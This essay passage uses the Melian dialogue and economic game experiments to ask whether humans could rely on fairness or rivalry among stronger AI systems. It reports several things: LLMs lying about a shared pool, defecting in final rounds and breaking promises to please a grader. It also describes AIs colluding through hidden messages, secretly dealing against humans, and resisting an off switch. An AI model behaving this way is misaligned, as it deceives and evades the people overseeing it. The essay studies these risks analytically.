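The American philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has defended the theory in another way. Strong parties who deal with one another repeatedly could agree to punish any among them who neglects the vulnerable. The vulnerable would then be safe without any power of their own, and each strong party would treat them well out of self-interest. The Greek custom of respecting neutrals could have worked like this if other cities had punished Athens for its treatment of Melos. They did not, and the theory does not require them to, because a community in which no one punishes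 neglect of the weak is just as stable as one in which everyone does.

### Weil's reversal

Simone Weil (1909–1943) was a French philosopher who worked in factories and was at different times a pacifist, a militant and a mystic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simone Weil*, 2018). Her notebooks mention Thucydides several times, and Davis writes in *Why We Return to Simone Weil* that she returned to him in 1939, the year the Second World War began. She discussed Melos in a 1942 essay later published in *Waiting for God*.

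Weil accepts nearly everything the envoys say about how people behave. She says that two parties who need each other's consent look for terms both can accept, but when one is much stronger, there is only one will, and the strong handle the weak as a man handles a piece of material. She even admires how clearly the envoys see this.

Weil rejects only the Athenian envoys' conclusion about justice. When equals treat each other fairly, they do so out of necessity, so their fairness deserves no particular credit. For her, justice means that the stronger party behaves exactly as if the weaker were its equal. She insists on "exactly", down to the tone of voice, because the smallest reminder of who is in charge can turn the weaker party back into a thing. The envoys say that gods as well as men rule wherever they can. Weil replies, as a Christian, that the true God has the power to command everywhere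 and does not use it.

In Thucydides, the Athenian envoys at Sparta in 432 BC boasted of being more just than their power required. The boast makes sense only if justice can apply where nobody is able to enforce it.

"As if equal" needs explaining, since equals also go to war, as Athens and Sparta had for years. Weil seems to want the strong to treat a refusal as final, even though they could override it. On that reading, Athens should have accepted the Melians' offer of friendship and sailed home.

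Weil's view avoids Barry's objection because it applies justice precisely to people with nothing to offer, but it gives them no security. She calls this virtue supernatural, meaning that ordinary human motives do not produce it, and Glaucon and the Athenian envoys more or less agree with her about those motives.

### Dividing money with someone who cannot refuse

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people behave that way. Güth and Kocher (2013) remark in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that take-it-or-leave-it offers are probably as old as mankind. Güth and two colleagues turned them into an experiment in 1982. In their ultimatum game, an allocator proposes how to divide a sum of money with a recipient. If the recipient accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

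Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) report that the vast majority of offers lie between 30 and 50 per cent of the money, and that recipients typically insist on more than a quarter. If players cared only about money, recipients would accept any offer above zero, so allocators would offer the smallest amount possible.

Allocators may make generous offers only because they fear a refusal. In the dictator game, the recipient must take whatever the allocator gives, which removes that fear. Average gifts then fall to between 20 and 30 per cent, so fear explains a good part of the generosity. But more than half of the allocators usually still give something to a person who can do nothing to them.

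Suleiman (1996), in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, studied the cases in between by multiplying both players' shares by a number δ (delta) between 0 and 1 when the recipient refuses. At δ = 0, refusal leaves both players with nothing, as in an ordinary ultimatum game, while at δ = 1 it changes nothing and the allocator is a dictator. At δ = 0.9, an allocator who keeps 70 and offers 30 ends up with 63 after a refusal, and the recipient with 27.

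A selfish allocator who offers *x* out of 100, and expects a refusal with probability *r*, can expect to keep

(100 − *x*) × [1 − *r* × (1 − δ)]

Suppose everyone accepts an offer of 50 and half of all recipients refuse 20. When δ is 0, offering 20 earns the allocator 80 × 0.5 = 40 on average, less than the 50 from offering half. When δ is 0.9, offering 20 earns 80 × 0.95 = 76 on average, while offering half still earns 50, so an allocator who was being fair out of prudence should offer less.

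van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, checked who stops. They first gave students at Leiden nine choices about points for themselves and a stranger, such as 500 each, or 560 against 300, or 500 against 100. Students who mostly chose equal shares counted as "prosocial", and those who mostly maximised their own points or their lead over the other as "proself". Of the 160 students the researchers could classify, 89 were prosocial. Each student then divided 100 chips, worth about four dollars in all.

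| Average chips offered | Refusal destroys everything | Refusal costs each side 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial students | 48.38 | 44.80 |
| Proself students | 45.78 | 31.72 |
| All | 47.30 | 38.65 |

The two groups made almost the same offers when the recipient could do real damage. Only the proself students cut their offers significantly when the recipient was weak, even though they expected recipients to dislike the lower offers and quite possibly refuse them. In a companion experiment at Maastricht, each chip was worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient. Proself students offered 58 chips on average when the recipient knew this and 43 when the recipient did not, while prosocial students offered 59 and 56. The envoys therefore described some people fairly well, but Glaucon was wrong to say that everyone would use the ring.

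### Little power and none

van Dijk and colleagues stopped at 0.9, on the ground that with δ at 1 the recipient has no say and there is hardly a game left. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, took that last step, comparing recipients who had little power with recipients who had none. Allocators lowered their offers as power shifted in their favour, as the Athenian account predicts. When the recipient had no power whatever, offers went up again.

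Their explanation is that allocators bargain with a recipient who has a little power, because they still see an opponent, but feel responsible for a recipient who has none, because that person's welfare is entirely in their hands. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt had suggested the same. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* summarises it as finding that people in the dictator's position felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly than people making ultimatum offers did.

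In the 2008 experiments, recipients preferred more power to less and were especially keen to avoid having none, because they expected to do worse without it. A real veto does help, since dictators on average give less than people who face one, but recipients were wrong to expect that losing their last small remnant of power would leave them worse off.

If that pattern carried over to Melos, the Melians were in the worst possible position. They had enough power to make Athens spend some months and money, which made them an opponent, but far too little to make them a partner. The envoys' ground rules also worked against the Melians, because a conversation restricted to interests and chances leaves little room for anyone to feel responsible.

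The fall in offers to weak recipients is better supported than the rise for powerless ones. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, studied students in Zürich who played online, anonymous to each other and to the experimenters. Each pair divided a chore of 300 simple additions instead of money, and a refusal raised the total to 600. In one version, refusing always left the responder with more work. For example, a proposer might offer to do 30 sums and leave 270, and a refusal would then give the proposer 270 and the responder 330. Over 98 completed games, proposers made the offers that suited them best more often when the responder was weak than when they themselves were weak. Players' donations to the Red Cross did not vary with their power. Power seems to have changed what people thought they could get away with but hardly changed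 their concern for others. Every responder could still hurt the proposer, so the study does not test what happens when the responder cannot.

Hume's remark about resentment also has some support. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) found that the effect of a recipient's anger depends on whether the allocator expects low offers to be refused, and that anger can backfire. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, reports that people who see their position as weak accept unfair offers more often, although some of those who had to accept did so grudgingly and retaliated when they could.

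### From students to states

A student giving away a dollar or two faces a very different choice from an assembly voting on a war. Recipients, at least, behave differently when the sums are larger. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported ultimatum games in villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of work. Only one of the 24 recipients at that level refused, although the offers were low. The Melians refused with far more at stake, but they thought they might win, whereas a recipient in the ultimatum game knows that refusing brings nothing.

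The lack of an audience in the dictator game probably matters more. Experimenters take care to keep choices private because they want to know what people do when nobody will judge them. States almost never act in private. Onlookers can shame a powerful state into restraint, but Athens feared that its subjects would take restraint for weakness and revolt.

Allocators in the laboratory have no reason to fear the recipient, who cannot retaliate later with an ally's help. They feel responsible for someone harmless, whereas a neutral with good harbours can be a threat to a state that expects another war. States also act through groups and agents. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three made lower ultimatum offers than individuals did, and generals under orders have even less freedom to be kind than a committee. How a state gained its power may also matter. *Power gained,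 power lost* (2008) followed people as they moved between the ultimatum and dictator games. Those who gained power raised their demands sharply, while those who lost it hardly lowered them. Athens had also gained power, growing from the leader of an alliance into its master within a lifetime.

For these reasons, the experiments cannot predict what a hegemon will do. But they do show that the envoys' claim is not a law of human nature, because many people share with others who cannot force them to.

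Athenian citizens sometimes felt the same concern for people in their power. Thucydides writes that they reopened the case of Mytilene, which they had already defeated, because they had begun to think it cruel to destroy a whole city instead of only the guilty (3.36). The second vote was nearly a tie, and Diodotus argued for sparing the city only on the grounds of Athens's interest, so we can't know how many citizens voted out of pity. Eleven years later the Melians were just as helpless once they had surrendered, but there is no record that the Athenians reconsidered.

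## Would appeals to fairness protect humans among stronger AI systems?

The Melians were at least pleading with other people, the Athenians, who had once reversed a decision to kill the men of defeated Mytilene. Some AI researchers worry that humans may one day depend on the restraint of AI systems that have no human feelings to appeal to.

In this analogy, humans take the place of the Melians, unable to force the AI systems to do anything or to do them much harm. The AI systems take the place of Athens and Sparta, each able to override humans, though perhaps not one another. People can still retrain or switch off today's systems, so the comparison concerns a possible future. It matters mainly if some of the systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended, because humans would not need to persuade an AI that already shared their goals.

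Carney quoted the Athenian line in a speech that also discussed AI, but his concern was for countries. Writers who plead directly with a future superintelligence make the Melians' argument without mentioning Melos. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023) gives such an AI reasons to preserve humanity. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* compares humans' position to that of insects. Humans facing a superintelligence would be more like Hume's creatures, who are rational but cannot make anyone feel their resentment, than like the Melians, who held out for months.

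*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues, more hopefully, that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans or avoid them. But the argument draws on how agents behave when all of them are powerful, and humans are not powerful in the Melian analogy.

### Values put there on purpose

The Melians had no part in forming Athenian values, but humans train AI systems, so a plea for fairness might reach a system that its developers had taught to be fair. Weil thought that treating the weak exactly as equals was beyond ordinary human motives. Developers do not have to rely on those motives, because they can reward the behaviour they want many thousands of times.

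This is the main reason to think humans could do better than the Melians. It holds only if training produces a concern for the weak that lasts after humans have lost the power to correct it. Nobody can test that directly yet, but researchers have tested how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, treat partners who cannot retaliate.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues had eight models divide money in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, while people give away about 28 per cent on average. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, and only Qwen noticeably tended to keep more.

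These results are less reassuring than they look, because the models lost nothing by giving away half of an imaginary ten dollars. The equal split may only show which answer they have learned is proper. Small changes in wording also mattered. Gemini was far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It gave away 46.4 per cent under neutral instructions, 49.1 per cent when told to be generous and 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish instructions. Strengthening the generous pattern under neutral instructions moved the model towards an equal split, and strengthening the selfish one moved it towards giving nothing.

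The same adjustment worked in other games. In the trust game, a player gives money to a partner, who may or may not return some of it. The model normally gave 16.4 per cent of its money, but this rose to 43.2 per cent with the generous adjustment and fell to 2.8 per cent with the selfish one. The model's generosity is therefore more than a memorised answer to one puzzle, but whoever controls the model can reduce it as easily as increase it. A trained sense of fairness would protect humans only as long as nobody with access, human or AI, wanted to remove it.

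### Bosses and kings

A player with more at stake may behave differently. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) put four copies of a model in charge of a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

In one version, all four players were equal, and each could take up to $30 a round. In another, a "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. Borah ran each version five times per model and compared the kings' first moves with those of people in an earlier experiment.

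| Player | King's first taking | Games lasting 12 rounds: equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $18.16 | – | – | – |
| o3 | $12.60 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | $28.80 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 is the most striking case, because its groups always lasted when the strongest player had a limit and never did when the limit was removed. The titles "king" and "peasant" don't explain the results, since two of the models behaved almost identically when Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters.

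When the king could also tell the others the size of the pool, kings played by these six models gave a false figure in 94 per cent of rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less.

The comparison with people favors the models. The human kings played a single round, in which every $3 a player took was worth $1 to that player and every $3 left in the pool was worth 75 cents to each of the four players. A selfish human king would have taken everything, so the average taking of $18.16 shows real restraint. The AI kings had eleven more rounds to come, which gave even a selfish one good reason to preserve the pool, yet four of the six took more than people did.

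This also means that an AI king's restraint in the early rounds is poor evidence of fairness. The final round is more informative because the king no longer gains from restraint. In the long-lasting games that Borah describes in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, then took a large share.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found the same temptation in games between equals. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who betrays in the last of ten rounds cannot be punished for it. People cooperate in that round only about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of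 the games until the ninth round, and never in the tenth.

Before the last round, nobody could have told from cooperation alone which of these two models would betray a partner who could no longer respond. Humans would have the same difficulty with a stronger AI, and they would have much more to lose if they guessed wrong.

Results for one version of a model are also a poor guide to the next. Overall cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. Developers have since released far stronger models.

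In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) rewrote seven standard games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, without changing the payoffs. A model's behaviour in some versions was often a poor predictor of its behaviour in another, though predictions were better for a model trained to reason at length. If redescribing a ten-dollar game can change a model's choice, its choices in such games are weak evidence of how it would treat a defeated humanity.

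Other results are also discouraging. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that models often ignored an explicit moral context when acting morally would lower their payoff. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that some leading models consistently exploited weaker ones in negotiation games.

In *PowerBench* (2026), by contrast, models favoured humans. They refused to help AI agents more often than they refused humans who made matching requests, and the gap was wider for requests that would shift power and for more capable models. This suggests that current training does not make models side with other AIs in general, though a model can be wary of other AIs and still be unfair to humans.

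None of these experiments varies the weaker player's power in steps, as Suleiman did with people. Borah varied how much the strong player could take, but the peasants could never speak or punish. So nobody knows whether language models, like some of Suleiman's participants, exploit a partner with little power but become more generous to one with none. This gap matters because humans might have little power for a time before they had none.

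### Fair while someone is grading

A model may also behave well only because it expects someone to reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model will come to share their goals, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader will score well.

The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and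 the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

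The late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well, and mostly broke it otherwise. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning. The tendency to side with the grader grew during ordinary training for ability, though nobody had set out to teach it. The researchers found it much stronger in versions of another model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Safety training might have reduced it, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking a good score could pass safety training as well.

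A model that is fair only to earn a good score would resemble Glaucon's shepherd with the ring, since it would stop being fair when nobody was left to grade it. Humans would be pleading for fairness at that very point, because they could no longer reward or correct the AI. This weakens the hope that trained values would spare humans the Melians' fate, but does not destroy it. A model that had come to care about the weak would stay fair without a grader, though current tests cannot reliably identify such a model.

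The 9 per cent figure suggests another way humans might be safe. A model that seeks approval could treat the weak well as long as it believed someone stronger might still be judging it.

### The possibility of a stronger judge

At 5.90, the Melians warn that Athens might one day need fairness itself. A similar argument applies to AI. An agent that dominates humans cannot be certain that no other agent is stronger. If a stronger agent might judge it by how it treated the weak, it has a selfish reason to spare them.

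The mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that would surpass human intelligence, is said to have proposed a rule of this kind. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, paraphrased it in a 1993 essay as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". Vinge said that he could not find where Good had written it, and that the benefit of following it was hard to state.

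In a 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a possible reason for civilisations to behave well. If none can be sure that it is not simulated, each has to consider that its simulators may reward or punish its conduct. This applies even to the one real civilisation, because it could not know that it was real. His *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) considers defining an AI's goals partly by what superintelligences elsewhere would want, so that the AI would defer to them. His *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may already share norms, and that humans should build AI that would respect them.

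A simple condition shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the chance that a stronger agent will judge the AI, *d* the amount by which sparing humans improves its chance of good treatment, *L* what it would lose through bad treatment, and *c* the cost of sparing humans. A selfish AI spares them when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the AI values everything it has at 100, could lose all of it, and would give up 0.01 by leaving humans the Earth. If *p* is 1 per cent and *d* is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1, ten times what it gives up. Humans could therefore have an advantage over the Melians, because an AI with the resources of a solar system might hardly notice the loss, whereas the Athenians thought that sparing Melos would endanger their empire. If sparing humans meant giving up 5, perhaps because they could still build a rival to the AI, an expected benefit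 of 0.1 would be far too small to justify it.

The AI may also be sure that it has no equal. If it had searched its surroundings and found none, it might put *p* at one in a million, and the benefit would fall to 0.00001. The search could hardly rule out a simulation, but the AI might not care about a possibility it could never test.

The value of *d* is more doubtful still. Sparing humans helps the AI if a stronger agent examines its record and rewards kindness, or if the two reason so similarly that the AI can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, but it does not by itself make the stronger agent merciful. An AI that thinks itself unlike any stronger agent would not expect one to choose as it did. An agent that examines the AI's record might see nothing wrong with conquest, just as the Athenians believed the gods would not object to theirs. It might even dislike mercy,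 or object to the AI's having left resources unused, which would make *d* negative.

Events after Melos gave the argument only modest support. Lysander's allies spared Adeimantus, apparently for his restraint, but Sparta also spared Athens, which had shown the Melians no restraint. An AI that studied this history would find that *d* was sometimes, but not reliably, above zero.

### A letter to a successor

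Chakrabarti (2025) turned these considerations into a letter to future AIs, revising the appeal that Miller and his co-authors had published two years earlier. He hopes the letter will end up in training data. He assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates humans and argues mostly from its self-interest, as the Melians did after the Athenians ruled out arguments from justice.

Several of Chakrabarti's arguments rely on the possibility that someone will judge the AI's conduct. The AI might be in a simulation designed to test it, or might one day meet aliens who would ask what had happened to its makers. Another AI, loyal to humans, might be hiding from it. Chakrabarti also suggests that the AI will eventually create agents too far away for it to control, because no signal travels faster than light. If it spares its makers, it helps establish a norm that those agents may follow. This is one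 of his better arguments because it does not require a stronger agent to exist already. However, it assumes that the AI's creations would learn from its example, and an AI that could design their values directly might not need to set an example.

Chakrabarti concedes that the AI will probably already know all these arguments and be able to refute them. Alexey Turchin, who wrote an earlier letter of this kind, answered a similar doubt in a discussion of *Message to Any Future AI* by explaining that he was addressing a young AI, above human level but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful. That is sensible, since such an AI would have the most reason to be unsure of its position. His critic replied that people would argue for human survival whether or not it served the AI's interests. An AI would therefore learn little from their having argued for it, and would have to judge the arguments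 for itself.

A successful appeal might also achieve less than hoped. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that an AI persuaded to keep humans alive might have no reason to give them lives worth living. Thera kept its people by becoming a subject of Athens, but Athens needed self-supporting farmers and taxpayers. An AI that kept humans only as evidence of its good character might need very few of them. Miller still hopes mainly that an AI will see some practical benefit in preserving humanity. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, he cautiously puts the chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent.

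If a letter like Chakrabarti's has an effect, it may be more through training than persuasion. A model trained on many texts in which the strong spare the weak might become somewhat more inclined to spare the weak itself, whether or not the arguments are sound. Nobody has shown that this works, and further training could remove the inclination.

### Saying what one wants

The Melians could state their request, and the Athenians fully understood it when they refused. Conitzer doubts that humans could explain themselves as well to a superintelligence, even one that wanted to help them.

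Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, as far as the ants' own ideas allow. In one version, the humans take satisfaction in killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no idea what a farm is. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead ants infected with a fungus away from the colony but may not use medicine against it, and many colonies die. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. The council ends up sending some ants into space at nearly the speed of light, and Conitzer questions whether ants have any real preference about such things.

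If AI is only moderately more intelligent than people, people could still understand its plans with time and help, and much of this difficulty would disappear. Humans might also ask for less than Conitzer's ants, who want to be looked after. The Melians asked mainly to be left alone, a request that seems easier to explain.

But even that request depends on a shared idea of what counts as interference. Athens and Melos both understood that landing troops or demanding silver was interference. An AI might dim the sunlight slightly, or change how people form opinions, without doing anything humans had thought to forbid. A fair-minded AI would have to decide for itself whether humans would object, and they might never learn of the change.

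## Would a rival AI rescue humans?

Humans who could not persuade a stronger AI to be fair might still hope that another AI would stop it. If several strong AIs watched one another closely enough, they might deter each other from seizing everything. Humans could then live among them much as Argos lived between Athens and Sparta while it stayed out of the war.

Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against the hope that a balance of power among AI systems would keep the law in force. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answered that there would be a balance of power among superintelligences, "but not with us in it". He said they could coordinate with one another in ways that humans cannot, and would naturally form a coalition without us.

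D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky pointed out that lawyers cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought lawyers would not want to even if they could, because it would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said nobody knows how to build even one AI with such values.

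D'Angelo's comparison has some merit, because soldiers and police could overpower the citizens they serve, and in most countries they don't. But soldiers and lawyers are also citizens, with families among the people they could harm. A lawyer also needs the client's consent to settle a case, and a court can punish a lawyer who settles without it. People who can't follow what the experts say to each other are fairly safe if they can refuse the result and someone will enforce their refusal. Humans among stronger AI systems might have neither protection.

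The two then disagreed about why an AI coalition would harm humans. Yudkowsky argued that people might build a competing superintelligence, that a burst of industry might boil the oceans, and that the AIs might want the atoms people are made of. D'Angelo answered that stopping people from building AI would be much easier than killing them, and that anything so powerful could easily preserve them. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that cared about humans even slightly could easily keep copies of their minds running on a small computer. They were therefore closer to agreeing on how easily an AI could keep humans in some form than on whether it would want to.

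### Why rivals might settle

Yudkowsky's prediction does not require the AI systems to like each other. Applied to AI systems, Fearon's argument about states implies that both rivals could usually gain by agreeing on a division instead of fighting. But what they divide can include bystanders' property.

Suppose everything on Earth is worth 100 and humans hold 20 of it. Two equally strong AI systems could fight over all of it, but the war would destroy a fifth, so each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. If they make peace and leave humans alone, they split the other 80 and get 40 each. If they make peace and take the humans' share too, they get 50 each. In this example, the whole gain from peace comes from the humans' share. But if humans can ensure that taking their 20 would do more than 20 worth of damage, the two AIs would do better to leave it.

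Two states often fight even when a bargain would be better for both, because neither can trust the other to keep it. A state that disarms may be attacked, and a rising state cannot bind its future leaders to the deal. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI could solve this problem. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them, but rival great powers have never trusted a common enforcer with enough weapons to control them both. Two AI systems might create such an enforcer by training a new AI together, checking each other's work at every stage and putting the weapons under its control. They could also inspect each other's code, while governments cannot see what each other's ministers are thinking.

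There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. Nobody can yet tell from the numbers inside a model how it will behave, one party might sabotage the new AI, and each method of checking would itself need checking. Rapid progress also makes promises harder to keep, because a party that expects to be far stronger next month will want better terms then. But the rivals could accept a deal without certainty if it looked better than war. This argument has not been tested, but researchers could start by checking whether models from different developers can work out each other's intentions more reliably than human experts can.

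Humans might also be unable to take part in the bargaining between rival AIs. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with a tribe that tries to play two hostile colonial powers against each other. The tribe's leader offers to guide the first power to the resources it wants and help it trap the second. But the powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, so the tribe is absent from most of the meetings that decide its future. Both powers soon learn of the scheme and use it as leverage in their own negotiations. The second power then makes the first a better offer than the tribe could, and the two cheat the tribe together, though they still hate each other.

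The same essay describes less familiar ways for AI systems to conspire. They could hide messages in ordinary text. Very good reasoners might think so much alike that each could predict what the others would agree to without communicating. They could also hand their resources to a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own. Humans could not safely join an arrangement of this last kind, because they could not check that the successor gave their goals any weight. An AI could teach them how to check, but it would gain nothing by sharing the resources with another party.

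One reader objected that engineers would not run AI systems this way. A system can answer one request and then lose all memory of it, without any information about who asked or whether anyone is watching. That would make a conspiracy much harder. But companies also want agents that can work on a project for weeks, and those agents need a memory of their earlier work.

In PowerBench, current models refused requests from AI agents more often than matching requests from humans, which is a little evidence that AIs would not collude easily. A more direct test would have models with conflicting goals supervise one another, let them communicate, and offer each a reward for reporting the others. If they still covered for one another, playing AIs off against each other would look like a poor plan.

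### The colonial comparison

European states fought one another for centuries, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia with fairly little fighting among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising. An African or Asian leader who relied on the European balance of power for protection would usually have been disappointed.

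A critic of the tribal example replied that colonisers mostly competed, and that indigenous peoples took sides among them with very different results. In North America, the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, seemingly in part because of their choice of allies. The correction is fair, but the United States drove most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, when no rival power was left nearby to help them.

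Siam, now Thailand, is a better case for the optimists. Britain held Burma to its west and France held Indochina to its east, and in 1896 they agreed to leave the centre of the country alone as a buffer between them. Siam stayed independent, though it lost outlying territory to both. These rivals also reached a settlement, but each preferred to share a border with Siam rather than with the other.

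Humans could be useful to rival AI systems as a buffer only if the systems had something like a border to keep peaceful. Two AIs that each controlled a continent might have a use for a buffer, but two that ran in data centres all over the world would have no obvious place to put one.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of such a settlement is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In both of its endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI make a secret deal.

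In one ending both AIs are misaligned. Each warns its own country's armed forces about the other country's new weapons, which sets off an enormous arms race. The AIs then propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want America and China to flourish. People celebrate the treaty, but Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it. It makes everyone rich for a while. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because it wants the land they live on.

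In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is honest with its overseers, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is not. The two secretly agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it accepts the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few extra per cent of those resources. The public treaty is a decoy, and the machinery that enforces it also enforces the secret terms. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

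The paper considers whether American officials could warn the Chinese by repeating the truth under a lie detector, and concludes that this would fail because China would not trust an American detector and its own AI might have rigged the Chinese ones. The Chinese government has power stations, soldiers and nuclear weapons, but it loses because its only adviser on the deal is its AI, which is also a party to the deal.

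The scenario is limited evidence because its writers chose every event in it. They compare their task to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than themselves. The scenario describes in some detail how two AIs could shut people out of a deal, which shows that the idea is coherent but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

### Could humans bargain for themselves?

The hope that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with, avoid or ignore humans rests largely on examples from biology. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but protect them as pollinators, and they mostly just swim away from jellyfish. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill humans, but also to avoid or cooperate with them, so on this view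 it gives no reason to expect killing in particular.

That last step is weak, because a more capable party also needs less from weaker ones. Bees are fairly safe because people have no good substitute for them, but an AI might find a substitute for nearly everything humans do. An AI that ignored humans could also harm them, as people harm plants and animals when they clear rainforests.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein examines the period when AI systems and humans are about equally powerful. Some bargain should exist here too, but Goldstein thinks it would be unusually hard to reach. Nobody would know how well an AI could fight, because there would have been no earlier war to judge by and test scores do not show how likely it would be to win. Many people would also assume that AI will always be a docile servant, so they would see no need to offer it anything.

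An AI that was still improving also could not credibly promise to keep today's terms once it was stronger. Humans might be tempted to attack while they still could, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. A compromise over an off switch would be especially hard to reach, because accepting the switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute.

If war came, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to respect them. Suppose, in Goldstein's example, that each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limit. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side then does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. An AI with no cities or civilians of its own could not exchange this kind of restraint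 with humans, so neither side could be confident that the other would hold back.

Goldstein does not apply this argument to a vastly stronger AI. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can do almost nothing to them. Humans could therefore bargain for themselves only while AI was strong enough to want a deal but not strong enough to do without one. After that, human safety would depend on another AI.

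### A rival that cares about humans

A rival's decision to rescue a weak party depends partly on what it gains from that party's survival, as Sparta's did. An AI indifferent to humans might still want to keep a competitor from getting their factories, as Athens wanted to keep Corinth from getting Corcyra's fleet. But destroying the factories might serve that aim equally well.

A rival that valued humans for their own sake could gain a lot from their survival, even if they had nothing to offer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give this as a reason to prefer several superintelligences to one. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, or sharing human values. If there is only one, humans have a 10 per cent chance of safety. If there are many, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side.

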